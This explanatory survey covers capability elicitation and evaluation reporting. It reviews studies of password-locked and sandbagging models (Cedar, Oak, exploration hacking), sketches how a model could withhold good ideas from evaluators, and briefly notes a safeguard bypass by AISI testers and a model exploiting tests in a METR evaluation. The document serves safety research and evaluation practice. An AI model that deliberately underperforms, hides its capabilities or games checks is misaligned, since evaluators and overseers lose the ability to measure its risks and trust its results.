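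Fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the lost performance on tasks with long answers, such as programs and mathematical solutions. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter gives the model less information than a full solution. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama-7B, recovered only part of the lost performance.

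Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a mark of right or wrong for each answer. It recovered most of the model's performance on programming but did worse on mathematics. The model had learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which rarely solved mathematics problems, so training had few correct answers to reward. Idea-first sampling is similarly limited because it can use only the ideas a model writes.

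These results may make elicitation look easier than it is. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. The study also did not test any prompting methods. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their models are poorly suited to such tests, because they made no special effort to train the models to resist prompts.

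*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, compared prompting with fine-tuning and with activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations in a chosen direction. The prompting methods included few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt, and prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the opening words of the model's answer. Hofstätter and colleagues also used circuit-breaking to make some models harder to unlock. This training method disrupts a model's internal representations, in this case when the prompt lacks the password that unlocks the hidden capability.

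The results depended on the task. On multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, prompting recovered the hidden capability from both kinds of model, though less easily from the circuit-broken ones. Combining methods helped, but activation steering did not. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the circuit-broken models recovered their capability only through fine-tuning on the task or anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Success on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence that a prompt will work on programming, where PlanSearch made its gains.

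### An audit that included honest models

Evaluators don't usually know in advance whether a model is hiding something, so *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mixed locked models with honest ones. A red team at AISI and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team tried to identify the sandbagging models.

One of the two, Cedar, was a version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its password was a series of three reserved tokens that ordinary text never contains.

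| Task | Cedar without the password | Cedar with the password | The smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 75% | 90% | 61% |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 44% | 48% | 39% |
| Intercode CTF (hacking puzzles) | 31% | 58% | 21% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 37% | 45% | 30% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 97% |

Cedar's mistakes looked natural because it had learned them from a model that really was weaker. The red team had also trained it on answers to many styles of prompt, after noticing that earlier versions improved sharply when they were shown solved examples. A locked model's resistance to prompting therefore depends partly on which prompts its makers prepared it for.

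The blue team tried solved examples and 16 other additions to the prompt, including psalms, fake administrator commands and an instruction to answer as the physicist Richard Feynman. Some honest models improved more than Cedar did. Taylor and colleagues later found no significant difference between the average improvement on tasks where a model was sandbagging and the average on other tasks. The blue team relied mainly on prompting and on reading transcripts. It classified one model out of five correctly and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy.

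Fine-tuning on a single correct transcript from each task recovered everything the two sandbagging models had hidden. One of them, Oak, underperformed only on the hacking puzzles, where it scored 28% by default and 41% with its password. Training on one transcript added about 35 points, which took Oak well past its password score. Even in these experiments, the score with the password is only a minimum for what the model can do.

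The method was less reliable for identifying which models were hiding capabilities. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on GPQA-Diamond from the same kind of training. For each model and task, the blue team kept the stage of training with the highest score, which tends to inflate every model's gains. Even with training allowed, the team classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking puzzles. A large gain after elicitation shows that a model had been scoring below its ability, but not that it did so on purpose.

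### Newer methods

Reinforcement learning can fail even when a model has the skill. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to avoid answers that would earn rewards. These models resisted reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on good examples quickly recovered the skill.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) used prompts that gave four open-weight models a reason to answer questions wrongly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. They then switched off some of the models' attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. They chose heads whose activity had become less closely linked to that of related heads when the model underperformed. This recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off randomly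 chosen heads, and it lowered scores by at most 1.25 points when the models answered honestly.

Niyigaba and colleagues found those heads by comparing each model's activity when it was told to answer correctly with its activity when it had an incentive to answer wrongly. An evaluator couldn't make that comparison with a model that underperforms regardless of the prompt.

A score can also be suspiciously low. Guessing on questions with four options gives about 25%, so a score far below that suggests that the model knows the right answers and avoids them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) looked for this pattern in small models told to underperform, and found that the models favored certain answer positions instead. The check would have missed Cedar too, because Cedar scored 37% on GPQA-Diamond, which is above chance.

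### No test of asking for ideas first

None of the methods described here involved asking a model to list different ideas and then write a solution from each one, so no one has measured how well idea-first sampling works against deliberate underperformance.

One of the blue team's 16 prompts came fairly close. It told the model to assume that the obvious answer was wrong and to look for what an earlier attempt had missed, much like the warning about intuition in IdeaSearch, but it asked for a single answer. Baobab had also been trained on examples of planning before acting, and it scored 52% on the hacking puzzles, compared with 63% for the model it came from. The same training taught it to overuse double negatives and repeat answer options, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of planning.

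A direct test would run both methods on a locked model, with and without the password, using the same budget. Suppose the locked model solves 20% of problems directly and 30% with ideas, while the unlocked model solves 50% directly and 70% with ideas. Asking for ideas first then recovers 10 of the 50 points between the locked model's direct score and the unlocked model's best score, or a fifth of the gap. If the comparison used the unlocked model's direct score instead, the gap would be only 30 points, and the same gain would appear to recover a third of it.

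The test would also need to include the weak model that the locked model imitates. If the weak model's score rises from 20% to 30% with its own ideas, the locked model's gain may be part of the imitation rather than a recovery of hidden capability.

The result is hard to predict. A model that learned to hide its ability in direct answers might still write good ideas, because a request for ideas is unlike its training. But Cedar learned to underperform by training on grade-school mathematics, chats and educational web pages, and it also underperformed on hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe.

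### Two kinds of bound

Developers often run capability evaluations to find an upper limit on the harm a model could do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two kinds of elicitation for this purpose. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what a person could get from a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building a harness around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets one on what the model might do if inputs in use bring out behavior that the test did not.

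A red team can stand in for attackers to estimate the upper limit of what they could do with a model. The argument depends on how the red team's labor and skill compare with the attackers'. A red team of a hundred full-time contractors, for example, probably outmatches any lone attacker. Prompting is good evidence here because attackers would use it too, and a red team that ignores a published method sets the limit too low. For instance, a red team that tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench only by direct sampling would have missed the large gain from PlanSearch. Redwood Research therefore applies the argument only while the model and its surroundings stay fixed, and advises developers to repeat the evaluation as methods improve. Repeating it is of limited use once a developer has released the model's weights, because the developer can no longer withdraw them.

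To set an upper limit on what the model might do in use, the evaluator needs to test a version that performs at least that well. Redwood Research describes how a developer could argue that prompting produces such a version. The developer first lists the ways a model might underperform, such as sandbagging, an aversion to harmful tasks, or imitating what a human would write. Training the model to be generally helpful should remove any of these problems that also appear during that training. The developer must then show that the remaining ones are unlikely.

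Sandbagging is the weak point in this argument, because a model could sandbag on only the few tasks that matter most, and helpfulness training would then never remove the behavior. Prompting therefore supports this second limit only if other evidence has ruled out sandbagging.

Redwood Research thought current models were not capable enough to sandbag so selectively, and suggested looking for an unusual pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Both reasons for confidence now look weaker. Jang and colleagues report that frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they know enough about their training, though they seldom act on such plans. Cedar's scores aroused so little suspicion that the blue team initially put the chance that it was sandbagging at 25%. Cedar shows that such a pattern is possible, but its makers trained it to underperform, so it doesn't show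 that a model would develop the pattern unprompted.

Fine-tuning can support the second limit even if evaluators haven't ruled out sandbagging, but only if the model also sandbags on the training tasks. When Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on tasks where it was not sandbagging, its score on the hacking puzzles hardly changed.

### A model that withholds its ideas

Idea-first sampling works poorly against a model that withholds good ideas as readily as good solutions. Suppose a model could solve a problem half the time if it tried, but holds back and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. Asked for ideas, it lists ten poor ones, each of which leads to a correct solution twice in 1,000 attempts. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts rises from 9.5% to 18.1%. An evaluator who saw the score nearly double might take 18.1% as close to the model's best, even though it would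 have a 75% chance of solving the problem in two attempts if it tried.

A model that withheld only its solutions would be easier to expose. It might list an idea that works and then write a faulty program from it. An evaluator could give the ideas to a trusted model and check whether that model does better with them than with its own. Labiad and colleagues passed ideas between models in this way, though not to look for sandbagging.

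If a model withholds its own ideas but carries out the ones it is given, supplying ideas might recover the capability. Redwood Research proposes this for models that avoid exploring in reinforcement learning. A person, or a model trained to imitate one, suggests a strategy, and another model checks that the model being trained carried it out competently.

That check is essential because a model can sabotage a good plan. Oak failed mainly by making incorrect tool calls, such as using the wrong field name, so having the right idea for solving a puzzle would not have been enough. Outside ideas also make the result harder to interpret, because a detailed idea may supply the capability the evaluator is trying to measure.

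### What a failed attempt shows

If an elicitation attempt fails, the evaluator can say that the model did not show the capability with the prompts, settings, budget and verifier used. Even a thousand failures in a row put an upper limit on the success rate only in that set-up. The model might still succeed with a different prompt, such as one containing a password the evaluator hasn't found.

A stronger conclusion requires knowing how often the method exposes a capability that a model is hiding. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding one. If the method exposes nine out of ten such models, and never raises the score of a model with nothing to hide, then a failed attempt lowers that chance to 1.1%. If it exposes only two out of ten, the chance falls to 8.2%. Nobody has measured this rate for idea-first sampling, so evaluators can't say how much a failed attempt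 should lower their estimate.

Even a measured rate would come from models that researchers deliberately trained to underperform, and natural sandbagging might work differently. Redwood Research argues that success on a few very different kinds of locked model would do much to answer this objection, though some doubt would remain. Such tests also cover only capabilities that researchers can already bring out, because they must know what a model can do before they can check whether a method recovers it.

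## What an evaluation report should state

Readers can interpret a score only if they know how the evaluator got it. Several organizations have published lists of what evaluators should disclose, though none is specific to idea-first sampling.

### What existing documents ask for

The most detailed reporting standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, then wrote 28 criteria for the reports that developers publish with new models. For full credit on elicitation, a developer must describe its prompts, tools and sampling strategy in detail and give settings such as temperature. Other criteria cover the grader, the confidence intervals and the number of runs. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a flawed evaluation can get full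 credit if the developer describes it fully.

In March 2024, METR published guidelines for eliciting a model's capabilities. It recommended that evaluators improve the prompts and harness on a development set of tasks, then run the result on a separate test set, to guard against tuning the method to the test questions. METR called its recommendations guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation, so they now matter mainly as an early template for later documents.

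The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how the industry body's member companies test for dangerous capabilities. Jo and Wilson's *Position* (2026) proposes an Evaluation Card, on which evaluators would explain what a higher score means, what skills the tasks involve, which sources of variation they controlled, and whether the conclusions hold under other assumptions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives advice to outside evaluators. UK AISI has standardized how its own teams run elicitation experiments.

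| Document | Requirement or aim, quoted | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | "resource ceilings (e.g. maximum inference time/tokens) and sampling parameters (e.g. temperature)" | Nobody |
| Elicitation guidelines, by METR | "use the highest-performing version" | Nobody |
| Report by the Frontier Model Forum | "proper elicitation of model capabilities, consistent testing protocols across models" | Nobody; it describes current practice |
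| Evaluation Card, by Jo and Wilson | "Which factors are averaged over or held fixed?" | Nobody |
| Playbook, by OpenAI | "turns, tokens, attempts/retries, wall-clock time, inference cost" | Nobody; OpenAI hopes to inform later standards |
| Elicitation practice at UK AISI | "more reproducible, comparable, and analysable" | The institute's own teams |

Official guidance is also mostly voluntary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES (2026), published a best-practice document for outside evaluators that covers capability elicitation. The document builds on AI 800-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

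The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice carries more legal weight. Developers choose whether to sign it, but they can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. McCaslin and colleagues describe tests for dangerous capabilities as a key component of the code.

A developer can get full credit under STREAM without comparing idea-first sampling with direct sampling. One criterion covers results under alternative conditions, such as different tools or safeguards, but McCaslin and colleagues say that changes in sampling strategy typically don't count. A developer who tested no alternatives can also get full credit by explaining why.

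McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of good reporting in which the evaluator generates five responses to each question, keeps the highest-scoring one, and then generates up to three more for questions with low scores. Even here, they don't specify whether the scores come from the answer key. If they do, the result is a form of pass@k in which the questions the model fails get up to eight attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would solve a question 41% of the time in five attempts and 57% in eight. If the scores come from a judge without the answer key, the result is closer to what a user could get.

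### What published papers disclose

Most academic papers omit part of the set-up. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, identified 18,574 papers that tested language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and programming. They could get the full text of only 4,766 and used a DeepSeek model to extract the settings from each. The table shows how many papers disclosed each setting, counting only the papers to which it applied.

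| Setting | Papers that disclosed it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Reasoning mode on or off | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Use of tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting in the audit's list | 1.18% |

The last figure represents 36 of 3,052 papers. It rose from 0.60% for papers published in 2023 to 3.00% for those from 2026, but none of the 705 education papers disclosed everything. The papers with full text came disproportionately from medicine and education, so they were not a random sample. A missing detail doesn't make a result wrong, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests.

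A paper could meet Gringras and Salahshoor's standard for full disclosure and still omit details needed to interpret an idea-first result. The standard, which underlies the 1.18% figure, covers prompting strategy, reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, scaffolding and the use of several agents, but not the number of attempts or the verifier. They also cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals, in which 49.1% gave the exact prompt and only 15.1% addressed the randomness of the model's output.

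Developers' disclosures may be getting worse. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the 2026 AI Index, which reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 over its past two releases. The transparency index covers much more than evaluations, so the fall is only indirect evidence about how developers report their tests.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for academic reporting called VERSIO-AI. Its three core items are the exact model version, the kind of capability the paper makes a claim about, and whether the model used reasoning. They estimate that reporting these three would take about 500 characters in most papers. A report of an idea-first result should include more items, but most of them are single numbers that the evaluator already has.

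### Which score should come first

A report that discloses everything still has to put one score first. The right score to put first depends on whether the reader wants to compare models, assess risk or know what to expect in ordinary use.

A standard set-up is best for comparing models, because a difference in scores is more likely to come from the models if both use the same prompts, tools and budget. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that a third party should run the evaluations in model releases with a standardized method, partly because developers change their methods in the rush before a launch. In its example, technical problems make three of ten planned trials invalid, and the developer may report results over five instead of running the test again.

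METR's time horizons show how such a standard can work. According to OpenAI, METR tests the models in each batch on the same tasks, with the same scoring and a small set of harnesses. When it expanded the tasks and moved to new software, it reported the change and retested models.

However, a standard set-up may still favor some models. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* acknowledges that developers may train models to work well with particular tools or in a particular harness. OpenAI suggests Codex CLI, its own open-source harness, as a shared option for coding agents. If OpenAI trains its models with Codex, running every model in that harness could favor OpenAI's models over competitors'.

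Comparisons between models can also affect safety decisions. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, a developer may judge a new model's risk acceptable because the model consistently scores below an older one that was safe enough to release. The sampling method could reverse that ranking, as PlanSearch reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, but if the same reversal happened on a benchmark that does, a developer who used only direct sampling would treat the more capable model as the weaker one.

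For risk assessment, evaluators need to use the strongest set-up that a capable user or attacker could plausibly build. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure". It cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute on simulated computer networks, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, and OpenAI advises reporting such a score as a lower bound. McCaslin and colleagues add that a model's best result may matter more than its average, because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm.

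The drawback is that "strongest" depends on how hard the evaluator tries. A team that spends six weeks on prompts will usually get a higher score than one that spends a day. The scores of two models may therefore reflect the teams as well as the models. OpenAI wants evaluators to label comparisons between separately optimized set-ups as comparisons of systems. It also warns that a test with a larger budget than real attackers have could overstate the risk.

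Results from the default set-up are the most informative for ordinary use. Most people ask a question once, with the product's normal settings, and have no answer key for picking the best of 128 attempts. A hospital or school choosing a product needs to know how often that single answer is right. Papers rarely make this easy to find out. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model and settings tested.

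OpenAI's playbook has categories for capability under strong elicitation, comparison under shared conditions, and the strength of safeguards, but no separate one for ordinary use. The closest it comes is a request that evaluators run OpenAI's models through Codex at least once, because people are likely to use them that way. OpenAI intends this as a minimum for capability tests, not as an estimate of what a typical user gets. A score obtained with a product's default settings goes out of date whenever the developer changes them, and a low one is weak evidence that a model is safe.

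No single number can serve all these purposes. A shared set-up can't be the best one for every model, and neither a shared set-up nor a model's best one has to resemble ordinary use. For example, a report that gave only the PlanSearch scores would not show that the four main models were almost equal on the first direct attempt.

An evaluation report should lead with the score that matches the evaluator's claim and put the other scores next to it, clearly labeled. This takes little extra work for idea-first sampling, because one pool of direct solutions provides both pass@1 and pass@k, and a second pool provides the score with ideas. The evaluator may still need a short separate run to measure ordinary use, since the settings that give the highest pass@k usually differ from the product's defaults.

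### What an idea-first result needs

The report should state who wrote the ideas, because that determines whose ability the score measures. METR has a useful rule for which kinds of help are legitimate. If a model keeps choosing the same unhelpful action, or lacks a fact that one sentence in every prompt could supply, METR treats the failure as superficial and tells evaluators to fix it. If the model lacks a hint specific to one task, evaluators may try to improve the model on the development set but should not correct the failure in the test.

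Under this rule, evaluators may tell the model to list different ideas, because the same instruction goes into every prompt, but they may not add a person's hint for a particular problem. The rule is less clear about ideas from a second model trained to help. METR allows evaluators to improve a model's tools and harness on the development set, so ideas from a helper trained on other problems could count toward a measure of what someone might achieve with the model. But the report must give the result as the score of two models and describe the helper's training.

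The evaluator should publish the prompts for ideas, for solutions and for direct sampling, because prompts can differ in more than the ideas, as Wang and colleagues' did. The report should also state how many ideas the model was asked for, how many it wrote on average, and how many solutions it wrote for each idea. In the GuidedSampling re-test, the Qwen models averaged fewer than two ideas per problem, so naming only the method would have misled readers about what the models did.

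Decoding settings need the same detail for both methods. Jo and Wilson explain why with a simple formula for a model's score on question i:

score = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the model's underlying ability on the question and εᵢ is random error. The other terms are the effects of the question's wording (x), the decoding settings (h) and the context (c), which includes the system prompt. Repeating a test averages out the random error but leaves the other effects in place. A narrow confidence interval from many runs at one temperature therefore gives no information about results at another.

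Using the same settings for both methods can still favor one, because a strict top-p limits direct sampling more than idea-first sampling. Jo and Wilson's formula adds the effects of settings and prompts separately, so it doesn't capture this interaction. An evaluator can account for it by testing each method over the same range of settings on a development set, choosing the best setting for each, and reporting the range tested.

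The report should show pass@k for every k up to the full budget. The better method at k = 1 may be the worse one at k = 10, so an evaluator who chose k after seeing the results could make either method look better. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to disclose whether they set their thresholds for interpreting a score before or after the test. Evaluators could likewise disclose whether they chose k before or after seeing the results. They should also explain how they calculated pass@k, because the usual formula can be wrong when solutions share ideas.

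The report should state the method's total cost, including the tokens the model read, the calls that produced the ideas, and any training. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost per success. A method that rarely works could still be dangerous if an attacker can afford to repeat it.

The verifier can change a result as much as the sampling method can. OpenAI cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which the model's estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about six when METR stopped counting successes in which the model had exploited the tests instead of doing the task. A report should identify the verifier, describe any check of its accuracy, and state whether the verifier had access to the answers. If a model does the grading, McCaslin and colleagues also ask whether the developer compared it with human graders or another model.

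The evaluator should also explain how it chose the problems. If it kept only problems that direct sampling had failed to solve, readers need the size of the original set and a baseline from fresh direct samples. A separate development set, like METR's, lets the evaluator choose details such as the number of ideas without using the test problems.

Finally, the report should list the set-ups the evaluator tried and dropped. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good prompts, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, as scores did for batches of direct solutions on DeepMath. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of the ten will be about 2.2 points (1.54 standard deviations) above the average. Reporting only the best prompt would make this chance difference look like a real gain. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing a prompt on the development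 set and running it once on the test set. METR treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a sign of overfitting.

### Whether publishing prompts helps attackers

The risk of misuse is a weak reason for a developer to withhold the general prompts used in idea-first sampling, because anyone can ask a model to list ten approaches to a problem, and researchers have already published prompts that do so. Publishing settings, numbers of attempts, costs and confidence intervals also gives an attacker little practical help.

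Other material could help an attacker if published, such as a list of ideas for making a pathogen more dangerous, a method for getting past a model's safeguards, or a helper trained to write ideas for hazardous tasks. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave such material out of the public report if they give it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which then provides a statement for the report. McCaslin and colleagues also let developers redact parts of example questions, as long as readers can still judge how hard the task is.

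A report can often describe a dangerous method without giving instructions. OpenAI explains that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute got past GPT-5.5's safeguards by using Codex to build a harness that inserted the same bypass pattern into each exchange. Readers learn that the attack was reusable and worked over many turns, but OpenAI doesn't print the pattern itself.

An independent statement is useful only if it is specific, because readers can't judge a comparison of two methods from a general assurance that the elicitation was thorough. For an idea-first result, the outside body could confirm that both methods were tuned comparably, that the ideas contained no answers, and that the list of dropped set-ups was complete. Specific statements would also help when a developer withholds prompts for commercial reasons, which readers can't easily tell from safety reasons.

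The size of a gain can itself be sensitive. If asking for ideas doubled a model's success on a hazardous task, attackers would learn from the published number that the method was worth trying. In that case the developer could give the full results to the outside body and publish only whether the model crossed a threshold set in advance.

### A specimen entry

The entry below uses Labiad and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with its own ideas on DeepMath.

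| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model solves more of the problems it usually fails if it writes ideas first |
| Model and date | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, released in 2024; results published in September 2026 |
| Idea writer | The same model, with no further training |
| Prompts | Analyze the problem and list specific ideas without solving it; then solve it using one idea as a hint (a full report would print the exact words) |
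| Ideas and solutions | One list of up to ten ideas; 128 solutions split evenly, or about 13 for each of ten ideas |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95 for both methods, assuming the same settings as on MATH; at most 4,096 tokens per response |
| Problems | 1,000 problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row |
| Direct sampling, fresh attempts | pass@1 0.23%, pass@128 19.0% |
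| With its own ideas | pass@1 0.82%, pass@128 33.8% |
| Gain at k = 128 | 14.8 points (95% interval 11.7 to 17.9) |
| Second test set | Omni-MATH 2, 1,382 problems filtered the same way: 11.3% to 15.3%, a gain of 4.0 points (2.0 to 5.9) |
| Cost | About 1% more than 128 direct solutions |
| Verifier | The same model, with access to the known answer; no comparison with a second judge |
| Other set-ups, pass@128 | Generic hints 22.6%; ideas from a 7B model 28.9% before training, 35.3% and 39.2% after two kinds of training |

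A full report would also plot pass@k for every k from 1 to 128. The next table shows how leaving one item out of the entry could mislead a reader.

| Missing item | What a reader might wrongly conclude | What the full entry shows |
|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | The model solves only a third of DeepMath, even with ideas | The test contains only problems it had failed 128 times |
| Fresh direct baseline | Ideas added 33.8 points | They added 14.8 |
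| Number of attempts | The model usually solves a third of these problems when asked once | It solves 0.82% of them |
| Idea writer | The model can reach 39.2% by itself | That score needed a trained helper |
| Ideas per problem | One idea would work as well as ten | Ten ideas shared the budget |
| Decoding settings | Strict sampling may have held the baseline back | The baseline used loose settings |
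| Cost | The gain may have come from much more computing | The ideas added about 1% |
| Intervals | Ideas from the 7B model that reached 35.3% are clearly better than the model's own | The 1.5-point difference is small compared with the uncertainty |
| Other set-ups | The whole gain came from ideas that fit the problem | Generic hints gave 3.6 points |

Problem selection has the largest effect on how important the result looks. If ideas added 14.8 points across all the DeepMath problems that the model rarely solves and made no difference elsewhere, the score on the whole collection would rise by only about 1.7 points.

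The ideas clearly helped on the test problems when measured by cost per success, as OpenAI suggests. With ideas, the model wrote about 380 solutions for each problem it solved, compared with about 670 with direct sampling.

The judge's accuracy is the weakest item in the entry. If the judge wrongly accepted one answer in 600, that alone would produce the entire direct score of 19%, and one in 310 would produce 33.8%. The real error rate may be much lower, but a reader can't confirm that from the scores.

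An evaluator could check this without rereading all 256,000 solutions, because the judge accepted only about 1,050 solutions that started from ideas and 290 from direct sampling. If a person reviewed a random 100 accepted solutions from each method, the report could state what share of each method's accepted solutions was wrong. If all 100 from one method were right, the true share of wrong ones would probably be below 3%.
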